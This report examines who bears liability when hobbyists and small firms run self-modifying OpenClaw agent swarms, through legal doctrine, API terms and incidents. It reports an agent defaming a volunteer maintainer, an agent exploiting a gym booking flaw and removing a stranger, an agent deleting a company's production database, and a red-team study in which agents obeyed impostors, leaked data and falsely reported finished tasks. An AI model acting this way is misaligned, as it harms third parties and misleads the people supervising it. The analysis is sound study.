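# Who Is Responsible When Hobbyists and Small Startups Run Self-Modifying AI Agent Swarms

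## The systems, the people behind them and the gaps in responsibility

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take actions (run code, send messages, change records) towards a goal over many steps. A swarm is several agents that work at the same time and pass tasks, messages or files to one another. Hobbyists and very small companies now run both on rented models. Some of their agents are self-modifying, meaning that they rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools as they run. When such a system harms a stranger, the loss falls on the person who set the system up (the operator), an organisation that supplied one of its parts, or the stranger. Most of the law that will decide between them developed around employees, tools and products, whose behaviour people could roughly predict.

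### From a rented model to a swarm

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It has no memory of the previous request and cannot open a file or send an email. The company that trains it, the model provider, usually keeps the model on its own computers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The customer pays by use.

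A second program, the framework, runs on the operator's side and turns the model into an agent. It combines the instructions, some notes from earlier work, the latest message and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the framework runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the full text back. This loop continues until the model returns an answer without a tool request.

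OpenClaw, the best-known framework of this kind, is free and open-source. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies that others can develop separately) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

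It is harder to say how many people run OpenClaw. When it became a nonprofit foundation in July 2026, its announcement reported growth of 4.5 million "new claws" a week without defining a claw. That rate would add more than a hundred million in half a year, so the figure probably counts downloads or installations rather than people. Some hobbyists certainly went beyond trying it out. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported early in 2026 that Mac Mini computers had sold out as hobbyists looked for dedicated machines to run their agents around the clock.

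OpenClaw keeps an agent's character and habits in plain text files on the operator's machine. AGENTS.md holds working instructions, SOUL.md describes a personality, and other files hold memories and facts about the user. OpenClaw copies the main files into the prompt when a session begins, according to its runtime documentation. The agent also has tools to read, edit and write files and to run commands, unless the operator restricts them. The operator picks a model by entering its name and the provider's name in a settings file.

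The agent does not need a person to start each task. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default instruction file, has it check email, the calendar and social media mentions on a schedule, two to four times a day. The template also allows it to do some work unasked, including publishing its own code changes to a shared repository. The template includes a safety rule: "Confirm destructive or irreversible actions the user didn't ask for." Models usually follow prompt instructions like this one, but software does not enforce it. The operator has to choose separate settings for that, such as limits on tools or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for the agent's work).

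A framework needs a way to carry messages between agents before it can run a swarm. OpenClaw's *Session tools* documentation describes tools that let an agent write to another agent, read its transcript, or start sub-agents that work in the background. OpenClaw treats a sub-agent's output as a report to the agent that requested it, with no power to override the user's instructions. Model providers sell similar tools. OpenAI's API has a multi-agent mode, still in beta, in which a root agent can start a tree of sub-agents, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can pass text from one of a user's sessions to another. None of this takes much skill to set up. The software behind Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university group's guide to its own experiments, starts an agent on a rented cloud machine with a single command.

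### What an agent can change about itself

Self-modification can mean anything from a new line in a notebook to a retrained model. An API customer can reach most of that range.

The easiest thing to change is the text that the framework feeds to the model. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default personality file, contains the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change. The AGENTS.md template contains an instruction to update AGENTS.md itself, or the relevant skill, after the agent learns a lesson. So the rule about confirming destructive actions is in a file that the agent has standing permission to rewrite. An edit carries over to later sessions until someone reverses it, and it affects every agent that shares the file.

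A skill is a written procedure for a type of task, sometimes with scripts attached, which the agent reads when the task comes up. People write and share skills, and OpenClaw agents also write their own. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation, the agent saves its method after a difficult task that the user is likely to want done again, and corrects a saved skill that turns out to be wrong. A background process also reviews a conversation after ten accumulated rounds with the model and saves anything worth keeping. By default, each change takes effect immediately. The program stores the earlier version so the operator can undo the change. The browser interface shows a notice, but notices in the operator's messaging app are off by default.

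As recently as June 2026, OpenClaw described a skill drafted by the agent as a pending proposal, which the user could revise before using it. Operators can still get drafts from the background process by changing one setting from "auto" to "propose". But the framework developer chose the default, and someone who installed the program and never changed the settings has gone from approving new skills to having the option of reversing them. The maintainers told GitHub that such choices are awkward because tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace brought complaints from users, while looser ones could expose the project to security incidents.

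An agent that can run commands can also rewrite code, including its own framework's, wherever it has permission on the operator's machine. OpenClaw's licence allows anyone to alter the program. Bau Lab describes agents that install the tools they need and fix the bugs they run into. After some weeks of such changes, the software on an operator's machine may differ from anything the framework developer published.

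An API customer cannot edit a rented model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model turns one text into another, because they stay on the provider's computers. Where a provider sells fine-tuning, the customer can supply examples, but the provider still does the training and hosts the result. To retrain the weights directly, an operator needs a model whose weights anyone can download and the hardware to train it. OpenClaw also works with such models. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) lists models on the user's own computer among the installation options, alongside API keys and existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions. An operator who runs a model locally has no model provider watching the traffic or able to cut off service.

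For ordinary API customers, self-modification changes the text and code around the model but not the model itself, though the effects can still be large. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adopts the term "runtime behavioural drift" for shifts in an agent's behaviour through accumulated interaction. This drift can happen without a new release from the model provider or the framework developer, so neither has an obvious moment to test the changed system.

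### The chain of parties

The model provider trains the model and sells access to it. The framework developer writes the software that turns the model into an agent. For OpenClaw, that is a foundation with a small staff and many volunteers. The operator sets up the agents, gives them passwords and a goal, and pays the bills. A platform is a service that hosts agents or where they act, such as GitHub, a social network or a cloud host. An injured third party is a person or business that is harmed by an agent and has no contract with the operator or the model provider.

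These roles overlap. Anthropic sells a model and also makes the Claude Code framework. Steinberger now works at OpenAI, where he leads a team working on product improvements shared with OpenClaw, and OpenAI is a major donor to the OpenClaw foundation. A lawyer looking for the party with the most influence over a given OpenClaw agent could not assume that the model provider and the framework developer were unconnected.

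Knowledge about an AI system is spread unevenly along the chain from developer to user. Reed and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London, with funding from Microsoft, describe this for regulated businesses such as banks. The developer of a model knows its limitations and common failures but not what customers will do with it. The firms that adapt the model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they make the choices closest to the harm. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. The group concludes that no party has a complete picture, and that putting the whole burden on one would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. A hobbyist both adapts and uses the system, so the chain is one link shorter. But hobbyists work in their spare time with their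 own money, without the compliance staff that a bank has.

### Five legal terms

To succeed in a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage.

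Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Someone who stores explosives may have to pay for the damage from an explosion even if they took every precaution. The claimant still has to prove that the explosives caused it.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong. An employer, for example, pays for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI agents because it presupposes a wrongdoer whom the law recognises as a person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that the law currently treats AI as software or property.

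Product liability makes manufacturers, and often sellers, legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. The claimant usually has to prove a defect rather than carelessness, though for design defects some courts apply a test close to whether the maker acted reasonably. Legal systems differ on whether software is a product and on which losses product liability covers.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses, usually including the cost of lawsuits. It normally comes from a contract and binds only the parties to that contract. An operator's indemnity to a model provider can therefore shift a loss between them, but it does not reduce what someone outside the contract may claim from either. If the operator has no money, the promise is worth very little to the provider.

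### Five ways for responsibility to fail

Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004. In Krook's summary of the argument, manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but it is hard to hold them responsible when an autonomous machine acts in ways they could not foresee or control. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

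Matthias focused on foresight and control. A stranger's claim against a small operator can also fail for more ordinary reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

An identity gap arises because sometimes nobody can find an agent's operator. Agents act through accounts, many of which carry no real name. Willison (2026) recounts in *4 posts tagged "openclaw"* how an agent using a GitHub account called "crabby-rathbun" published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a system earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. Maritime law lets the claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold.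 Pseudonymous accounts deserve more attention than this thought experiment because they are already common.

The fault gap arises when the claimant knows who ran the system, but that person and everyone else in the chain took reasonable care. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent. If an error was unforeseeable, a negligence claim would fail even against a rich and honest operator. The group argues that even people who choose to use a machine are not absolutely responsible in law for its failures, because responsibility depends on what they could foresee and on the precautions they took. The result of a claim therefore depends heavily on how precisely the operator must be able to foresee the failure. Many operators could predict that an agent with power to delete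 things will eventually delete the wrong one, even if few could predict the particular command it will run.

In the proof gap, someone may well have been careless, but the claimant lacks the evidence to connect the carelessness to the harm. Krook relates this to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which a company does harm but so many people contributed that no individual is clearly responsible. In a swarm, the contributing factors include the operator's instructions, the provider's training, other agents' messages and whatever the agents have written into their own files. Records can help, but only if they are kept long enough. OpenClaw keeps the newest ten versions of each learned skill and the newest 500 entries per agent in its log of skill changes, so a busy agent could overwrite the relevant version before anyone asks for it. The model's own explanation is no substitute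 because, as Reed and colleagues note, it may be plausible and have no necessary connection with the truth.

A claimant can also win on every point and collect nothing, which is the payment gap. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if they are too poor or too hard to reach for a court award to be worth pursuing. This gap is more likely when the defendant is a small company, because the owners of a limited company do not ordinarily have to pay its debts themselves.

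The control gap is that nobody may be able to stop an agent while it is still doing harm, such as sending messages or deleting records. A court can award compensation later, but the agent has to be stopped immediately. Even an operator at the keyboard may not know right away whether it has stopped. When a stop request is still pending after five seconds, OpenClaw returns the status "settling", which, according to its documentation, does not confirm that the work has ended. An outsider cannot issue a stop request. A model provider can close the customer's account, but the operator can then switch to another provider or a local model, and an agent with access to the settings file may be able to do the same.

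### The booking case

An invented case makes the competing answers easier to compare. Two people run a company with $30,000 in the bank. They spend $1,500 a month on a model API to run 40 agents, which is less than $40 per agent. The agents all edit one shared instruction file and write their own tools.

A booking service's software does not check whether whoever asks to cancel a booking has the right to cancel it. One of the 40 agents uses this flaw to cancel 3,000 strangers' bookings. Neither the booking service nor any of those customers has a contract with the company or the model provider. The booking service loses $400,000, about thirteen times what the company has in the bank.

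## Three incidents and one experiment

The invented booking case is based on a smaller incident in Melbourne in 2026, when an agent removed one stranger from a gym's waiting list. In two better-documented incidents that year, one agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer and another deleted a small company's database. A single agent did the damage each time, so we can learn little about swarms from these incidents. A group led from Northeastern University ran an experiment on its own OpenClaw agents, which shared a workspace and influenced one another.

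### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, reviews pull requests, the code changes that outsiders propose. The project was receiving so much low-quality machine-written code that it had begun to require a human behind every new contribution, and that person had to show that they understood the change.

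In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a minor speed improvement from the GitHub account "crabby-rathbun". The maintainers had reserved that task for beginners, and Shambaugh closed the pull request. In a comment that Willison reproduces, the agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior".

The post was about 1,100 words long. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things* reprints much of Shambaugh's first account. According to Shambaugh, the agent went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, looked up personal information about him, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology on the same blog but left the attack online. It did all of this, from submitting the code to apologizing, in one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity.

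The post persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. He could complain to Ars Technica, which took the article down and admitted the fabrication, but he had nobody to complain to about the original attack because no one had yet claimed the agent.

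The operator wrote to him anonymously six days after the attack, describing a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything the agent did. The operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, blog often and manage its own schedule. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

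The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, though the published denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the sense seems to require "did not". Shambaugh took it as a denial, as did The Decoder in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, which also quotes the accompanying apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

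The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down when it is right and to champion free speech. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and adds that everything else is "fair game". The file contains no elaborate tricks for getting around a model's training. It also includes OpenClaw's standard line inviting the agent to rewrite the file. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, but said that the agent had changed the file over time.

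Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He based his view that the agent acted alone on the speed of the work, its factual errors, and the difference in style, including the apostrophes, between the agent's posts and the operator's misspelt message. He also gave reasons to doubt that view. Outsiders have no logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, the operator could have sent it messages throughout the 59 hours, and the personality file could be an invention.

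Within the 75%, Shambaugh considered two ways the agent could have become so combative. The operator might have written the aggressive lines, which would fit the misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" Or the agent might have added them over a series of edits to its own file, since other lines read like machine-written text. He thought a mixture of the two was most likely.

Others doubted that the agent had acted alone. Willison thought the episode looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied a Developer* treated the operator's identity as still unknown. It pointed to an earlier entry on the agent's blog, a template with blanks for the day's topic and its "key insight". Gizmodo concluded that someone had probably directed the agent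 to produce dramatic posts, in which case a careless individual was responsible.

The operator's message partly supports this, since it confirms a standing instruction to blog. Gizmodo and Shambaugh therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both allow that the operator may have been careless, but they differ over how much that person directed, which would matter in court. If the operator ordered the attack, they used the agent to defame someone. If they wrote the combative lines and then stopped paying attention, they were arguably negligent, and a negligence claim looks fairly strong. If the lines came from the agent's own edits, Shambaugh would have to argue that the operator was careless to let the file change without reading it.

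Shambaugh could not bring any of these claims without knowing whom to sue, so this is mainly an identity gap. He found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. Shambaugh bore the loss, and there is no sign that the operator paid anything. In a comment that 12 Grams of Carbon quotes, he wrote that the affair had "completely upended my life", though he expected no lasting damage because he had responded quickly and most people had supported him.

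### The Melbourne waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his AI agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent was OpenClaw running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the software normally allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list.

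Accounts differ on what Andrew had asked for by then. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the ABC report. In that report, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent answered that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which had worked, and that Andrew was now third. When he asked it to reverse the change, it said it could not add the person back.

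Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (2026) describes an agent that went beyond its task and removed someone, although its user "had never asked it to do that". The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website instead* describes an agent whose only goal was to secure a place. In these versions, the removal follows from a simple request for a booking.

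The passage in Schneier is the closest to ABC's own words, and the agent's message reads like an answer to someone who had just asked about his position. Both versions can be literally true, because asking to move up a list is not the same as asking to cancel someone's place. What the user asked for still matters for fault. Nobody moves up a waiting list unless someone else moves down or leaves it, so a person who asks an agent to get him to the top can foresee that a stranger may lose out, while someone who asked only for a booking has a better defence.

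The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, commented the next day. ASD (2026) described the removal as achieving the user's request in a way he "didn't explicitly approve". That description also fits the version in which Andrew had asked to move up. The agency classed the incident as specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the person intended. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a human approve actions, particularly those that may affect other users. It told businesses with online services to expect agents to find weaknesses quickly, and to authenticate their users. It made no specific recommendation to model providers.

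Neither Anthropic nor the booking software's developer had responded to requests for comment when Engadget published *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Andrew called the incident "a warning signal to use it responsibly".

Identifying the person behind the agent was probably easier here than for Shambaugh, because a gym usually knows whose name is on a booking. It would be harder to decide who was at fault. Andrew could argue that he never told the agent to remove anyone. The developer of the booking software left out a basic check, but did not cancel the place. Anthropic supplied a general-purpose model and did not choose the task. There was also a small control gap, since the agent could take a person off the list but could not put them back. The other gym-goer bore the loss. Nobody is likely to test these arguments in court over a place on a waiting list for an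 exercise class, but somebody would over a loss as large as the one in the invented case.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that provides software to car-rental firms and other rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test system separate from the one customers use. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.

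The volume held PocketOS's live customer data and its recent backups. The agent had found an access token, a digital key meant for another program, and PocketOS had not realised how much it allowed. One request to Railway removed the database and the backups in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described the result on the social network X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

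Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* names them as Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model, and Railway, whose design let a single deletion erase the backups too. The confession in his title is a list of the safety rules the agent had broken, which it gave when asked to explain itself. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about details that came from the chatbot. Railway's record of the request and the token's permissions would be much better evidence of why the deletion succeeded.

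Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane publicly. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Cooper helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion, though a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks. Railway also patched its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Crane's post eventually drew 4.5 million views, and it is hard to know whether a customer without that audience would have had Cooper's help.

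The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and nearly halted some clients' business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. So PocketOS and its customers bore most of the loss, while Railway helped with the repair. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS and Crane as deployers of the system, though it also harmed them.

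PocketOS knew which agent had done the damage and which companies had supplied the parts, so it had no identity gap. It did have a proof gap, because the loss had several causes. The agent issued the deletion, the token permitted it, and Railway's design extended it to the backups. PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could find it. With a narrower token or separate backups, the company might have lost very little. Any claim against a supplier would have to separate that supplier's contribution from the others and account for PocketOS's own. There was also a control gap, because the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and stop it.

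PocketOS had contracts with its suppliers, and its rental firms had contracts with PocketOS. But a traveller who could not collect a car because of the outage would have had no contract with the company that ran the agent. The traveller's loss would probably have been purely financial, which would make a negligence claim harder.

### Six agents and twenty testers

Self-modification may have contributed to the attack on Shambaugh, but the accounts of the gym and PocketOS incidents do not mention it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied both self-modification and contact between agents in a setting where the researchers could observe them.

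The experiment used six named OpenClaw agents running on isolated virtual machines in the cloud. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted permission to run commands, and they could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Each had an operator, whom the study calls its owner. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, often acting as strangers with no authority over them.

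The paper describes eleven cases and reports at least ten significant security breaches. Many began with an agent doing what a stranger asked. One agent handed over records of 124 emails. Another disclosed bank and medical details, which the team had invented and planted in its mailbox. An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory and instruction files. In a test after the two weeks ended, an agent emailed a false and serious accusation against a named person to its whole contact list. The harm resembles what happened to Shambaugh, except that here a human deliberately triggered it.

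The agent Ash did damage without receiving a malicious request. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after some discussion, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The owner then had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

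In several other cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. This is a problem for any operator who supervises an agent mainly by reading its reports. MJ Rathbun's operator supervised it in much the same way, and had told the agent to keep a blog so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages.

Contact between agents could prolong or spread a problem. The researchers told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other, which they did for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers charge). The bill would have been small, but the two agents also did work that nobody had assigned. They designed a system for coordinating with each other and wrote a new skill for it, and Flux set up a background task with no end date to check for Ash's messages. In another case, an outsider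 planted rules in a document that Ash consulted for guidance. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the Discord server, and passed the document to another agent without being asked. If that agent had later harmed someone, its owner would have traced the harm to a file from somebody else's agent.

The same contact sometimes made the agents safer. When a researcher tried to manipulate one of them, another agent identified the attempt, and the two worked out a more cautious policy. The paper also includes five failed attempts by the testers. In one, an agent refused more than 14 variations of the same kind of disguised instruction.

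Even people with full access to the conversation could misread it. Before the planned test with Ash and Flux, an owner saw two agents answering each other, concluded that they were stuck in an endless loop, and took Flux down in a panic. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. Shambaugh had to judge MJ Rathbun's autonomy from outside, with much less information.

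When testers asked the agent Quinn about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its replies repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model provider's API. The incident suggests that a provider can interrupt a customer's agent in the middle of a task, and that the operator may not learn why. It does not show that a provider could recognise a harmful cancellation or a defamatory blog post.

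The experiment was designed to test whether such failures can occur, for which one example is enough, and did not try to estimate how often they do. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used their ability to schedule work for themselves and tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. Bugs in OpenClaw at the time may explain some of this. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, reported repeatedly telling that agent to respond without asking, so a determined hobbyist may be able to get an agent to do more unsupervised than the laboratory agents did.

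Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, not of agents. They ask, without answering, whether responsibility for the leaked emails lies with the person who requested them or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards. In discussing Ash's email, they observe that an agent's provider and owner both shape its behaviour, and they also leave open who is responsible when the values each has given it conflict.

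The laboratory experiment had hardly any identity gap, since the participants knew one another and the team kept the full Discord logs. The owners bore most of the harm, in wasted computing and hours of repair. The researchers were not trying to settle legal liability, so their open questions are weak evidence that the law has no answer. Still, those questions concern how much care the person who asked Ash to delete the email, the person who set Ash up, and the provider owed one another. Better records alone would not settle that, because everyone already knew who had made the request and who had set Ash up.

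### How often this happens

Four cases are too few to estimate how often such incidents happen, and the three incidents came to light in unusual ways. Shambaugh and Crane each wrote a detailed account that was widely shared. The gym story depended on an operator who was willing to discuss his own agent's mistake with a journalist. A person who loses a booking and assumes it was a glitch will not report an AI incident. By August 2026, though, the press was so interested in agents that one place on a gym's waiting list drew international coverage and a government statement. Larger losses would probably have attracted attention too, if anyone had connected them to an agent.

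Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an OpenClaw agent access to his messages while snowed in at home. He reported that it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts.

Published counts do not separate out this kind of harm. The PocketOS deletion is number 1469 in the AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI systems, not just agents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that lists the gym case as *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). The entry has an AI-generated summary, and its explanation for listing the case mentions possible indirect harm to other users, although one of them had already lost a place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*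 (2026) refers to "dozens of AI breaches" in which people set the goal and agents improvised the means. The article also covers OpenAI's own agents, so its figure is not a count of accidents among hobbyists and small companies.

Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many agents are in use, and that number is no clearer. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. But Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity there came from humans posing as bots. An insurer pricing a policy for the 40-agent company in the booking case would not know how many such systems exist or how many have harmed someone.

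## What API terms and platform rules say

An agent's operator has usually accepted the model provider's terms, the framework's licence and the rules of each platform where the agent has an account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold the customer responsible for what happens under the customer's account. These terms settle much of the question of responsibility between provider and operator, but much less of it for a third party such as the booking service, which did not agree to them.

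### Business contracts for hobbyists

A company's chatbot subscribers and API customers normally accept different contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to anyone with an Anthropic API key, whether a company or an individual, although they describe the services as "not for consumer use". Separate consumer terms cover the chatbot at Claude.ai. OpenAI's Services Agreement similarly covers the API and other services for businesses and developers, but not consumer services, according to the header reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026), which archives online contracts and tracks changes to them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) restrict the API to adults who build with Google's models "for professional or business purposes".

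A person who runs OpenClaw on an API key to get into a gym class is an ordinary consumer who has accepted a contract meant for businesses. Many countries protect consumers from one-sided terms, but it is unclear whether that protection would cover a hobbyist who clicked through a business agreement. All three providers allow for this uncertainty by limiting their liability only as far as the law permits.

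OpenClaw can also run on a personal ChatGPT or Claude subscription, but the software may accept a login that the subscription's terms don't allow. The choice of login can also change which contract applies, even for the same program. The legal notice for Google's *Gemini CLI*, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, lists one set of terms for personal subscriptions and another for business editions, and covers API keys under a separate heading. A small company that uses a founder's personal account may still have business obligations. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's ordinary terms of use require business users to defend OpenAI against third-party claims.

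Providers revise these documents often, so the dates matter. This section uses the Anthropic terms posted on 23 November 2026. Google's Gemini terms took effect on 23 March 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* still showed that date on 21 October. Google's general terms for all its APIs also apply. Google last modified them on 9 November 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out (Google, 2021).

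OpenAI's two relevant documents are its Services Agreement and its *Service terms* (2026). The *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and prevail if the two conflict. The Services Agreement clauses below follow the wording OpenAI published in May 2025, but a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) quotes the same exclusion of indirect damages from the newer version and summarises the same cap of twelve months' payments.

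| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an agent's actions | The customer, for all activity under its account | The customer, for all activity under its account and all use of outputs | The customer "solely", for what "agentic services" do |
| Duty to supervise | Customer judges where human review of outputs is appropriate | Oversight of "dots and related agentic features"; no express duty in the API section | Judgment and supervision in production; no automatic bypassing of requests for human confirmation |
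| Customer's indemnity to provider | Claims related to the customer's inputs or to breaches of usage rules | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to breaches of the agreement | Businesses only: claims arising from misuse, breaches, or content and data sent to the API |
| Provider's indemnity to customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None in these terms |
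| Cap on damages | Twelve months' fees, for either side | Twelve months' payments, for either side, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Six months' payments, for Google's benefit only |
| Warranty | None ("as is") | Service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None beyond the express terms ("as is") |
| Power to suspend | For breaches, legal problems or threats to the service, among other grounds | For breaches, legal requirements or security emergencies | For suspected breaches, without notice; can also end access for any reason |

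### Who has to watch the agent

Google's terms have the most explicit clause on agents. The customer must decide whether the agentic service suits the task, which data and systems it may reach, and how to supervise it once it is in real use. They must also not "automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation". MJ Rathbun's operator, who told that agent to respond without asking, would have come close to breaking such a rule.

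Google's supervision clause covers "agentic services, including the Computer Use API", a product that lets a model operate a computer. When OpenClaw calls an ordinary Gemini model, OpenClaw supplies the loop and the tools, and Google arguably supplies only text. An operator could therefore argue that the clause does not apply, though they would still have to follow the rest of the terms.

Anthropic's commercial terms have no clause specific to agents, but one general clause is broad enough to cover them. The customer must evaluate whether outputs are appropriate for its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing them. Anthropic defines outputs as the responses its services generate, which include a model's request to run a deletion command. Read literally, the clause therefore requires an operator to consider which tool requests a person should check before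 the framework carries them out. It does not list those requests and leaves the decision to the operator, who may be judging poorly if they let an agent run everything.

OpenAI added a duty to supervise agents in autumn 2026. On 29 September it announced dots, personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot runs on a separate cloud machine with a web browser and works with over 4,000 apps. On 30 September, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's service terms. The machine-written summary in its *OpenAI Service Terms* describes new duties to give clear instructions, set limits and monitor what the agents do.

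OpenAI's own page confirms most of this. Section 14 makes users "responsible for actions [agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes clear instructions, appropriate limits and the review of actions and communications. The word "monitor" appears only in the clause on purchases, where it refers to the user's payment accounts. The difference between reviewing and monitoring is small but could matter in a dispute. Someone who reads through an agent's actions every evening has reviewed them but has not monitored the agent. An evening review would not have prevented the data loss at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

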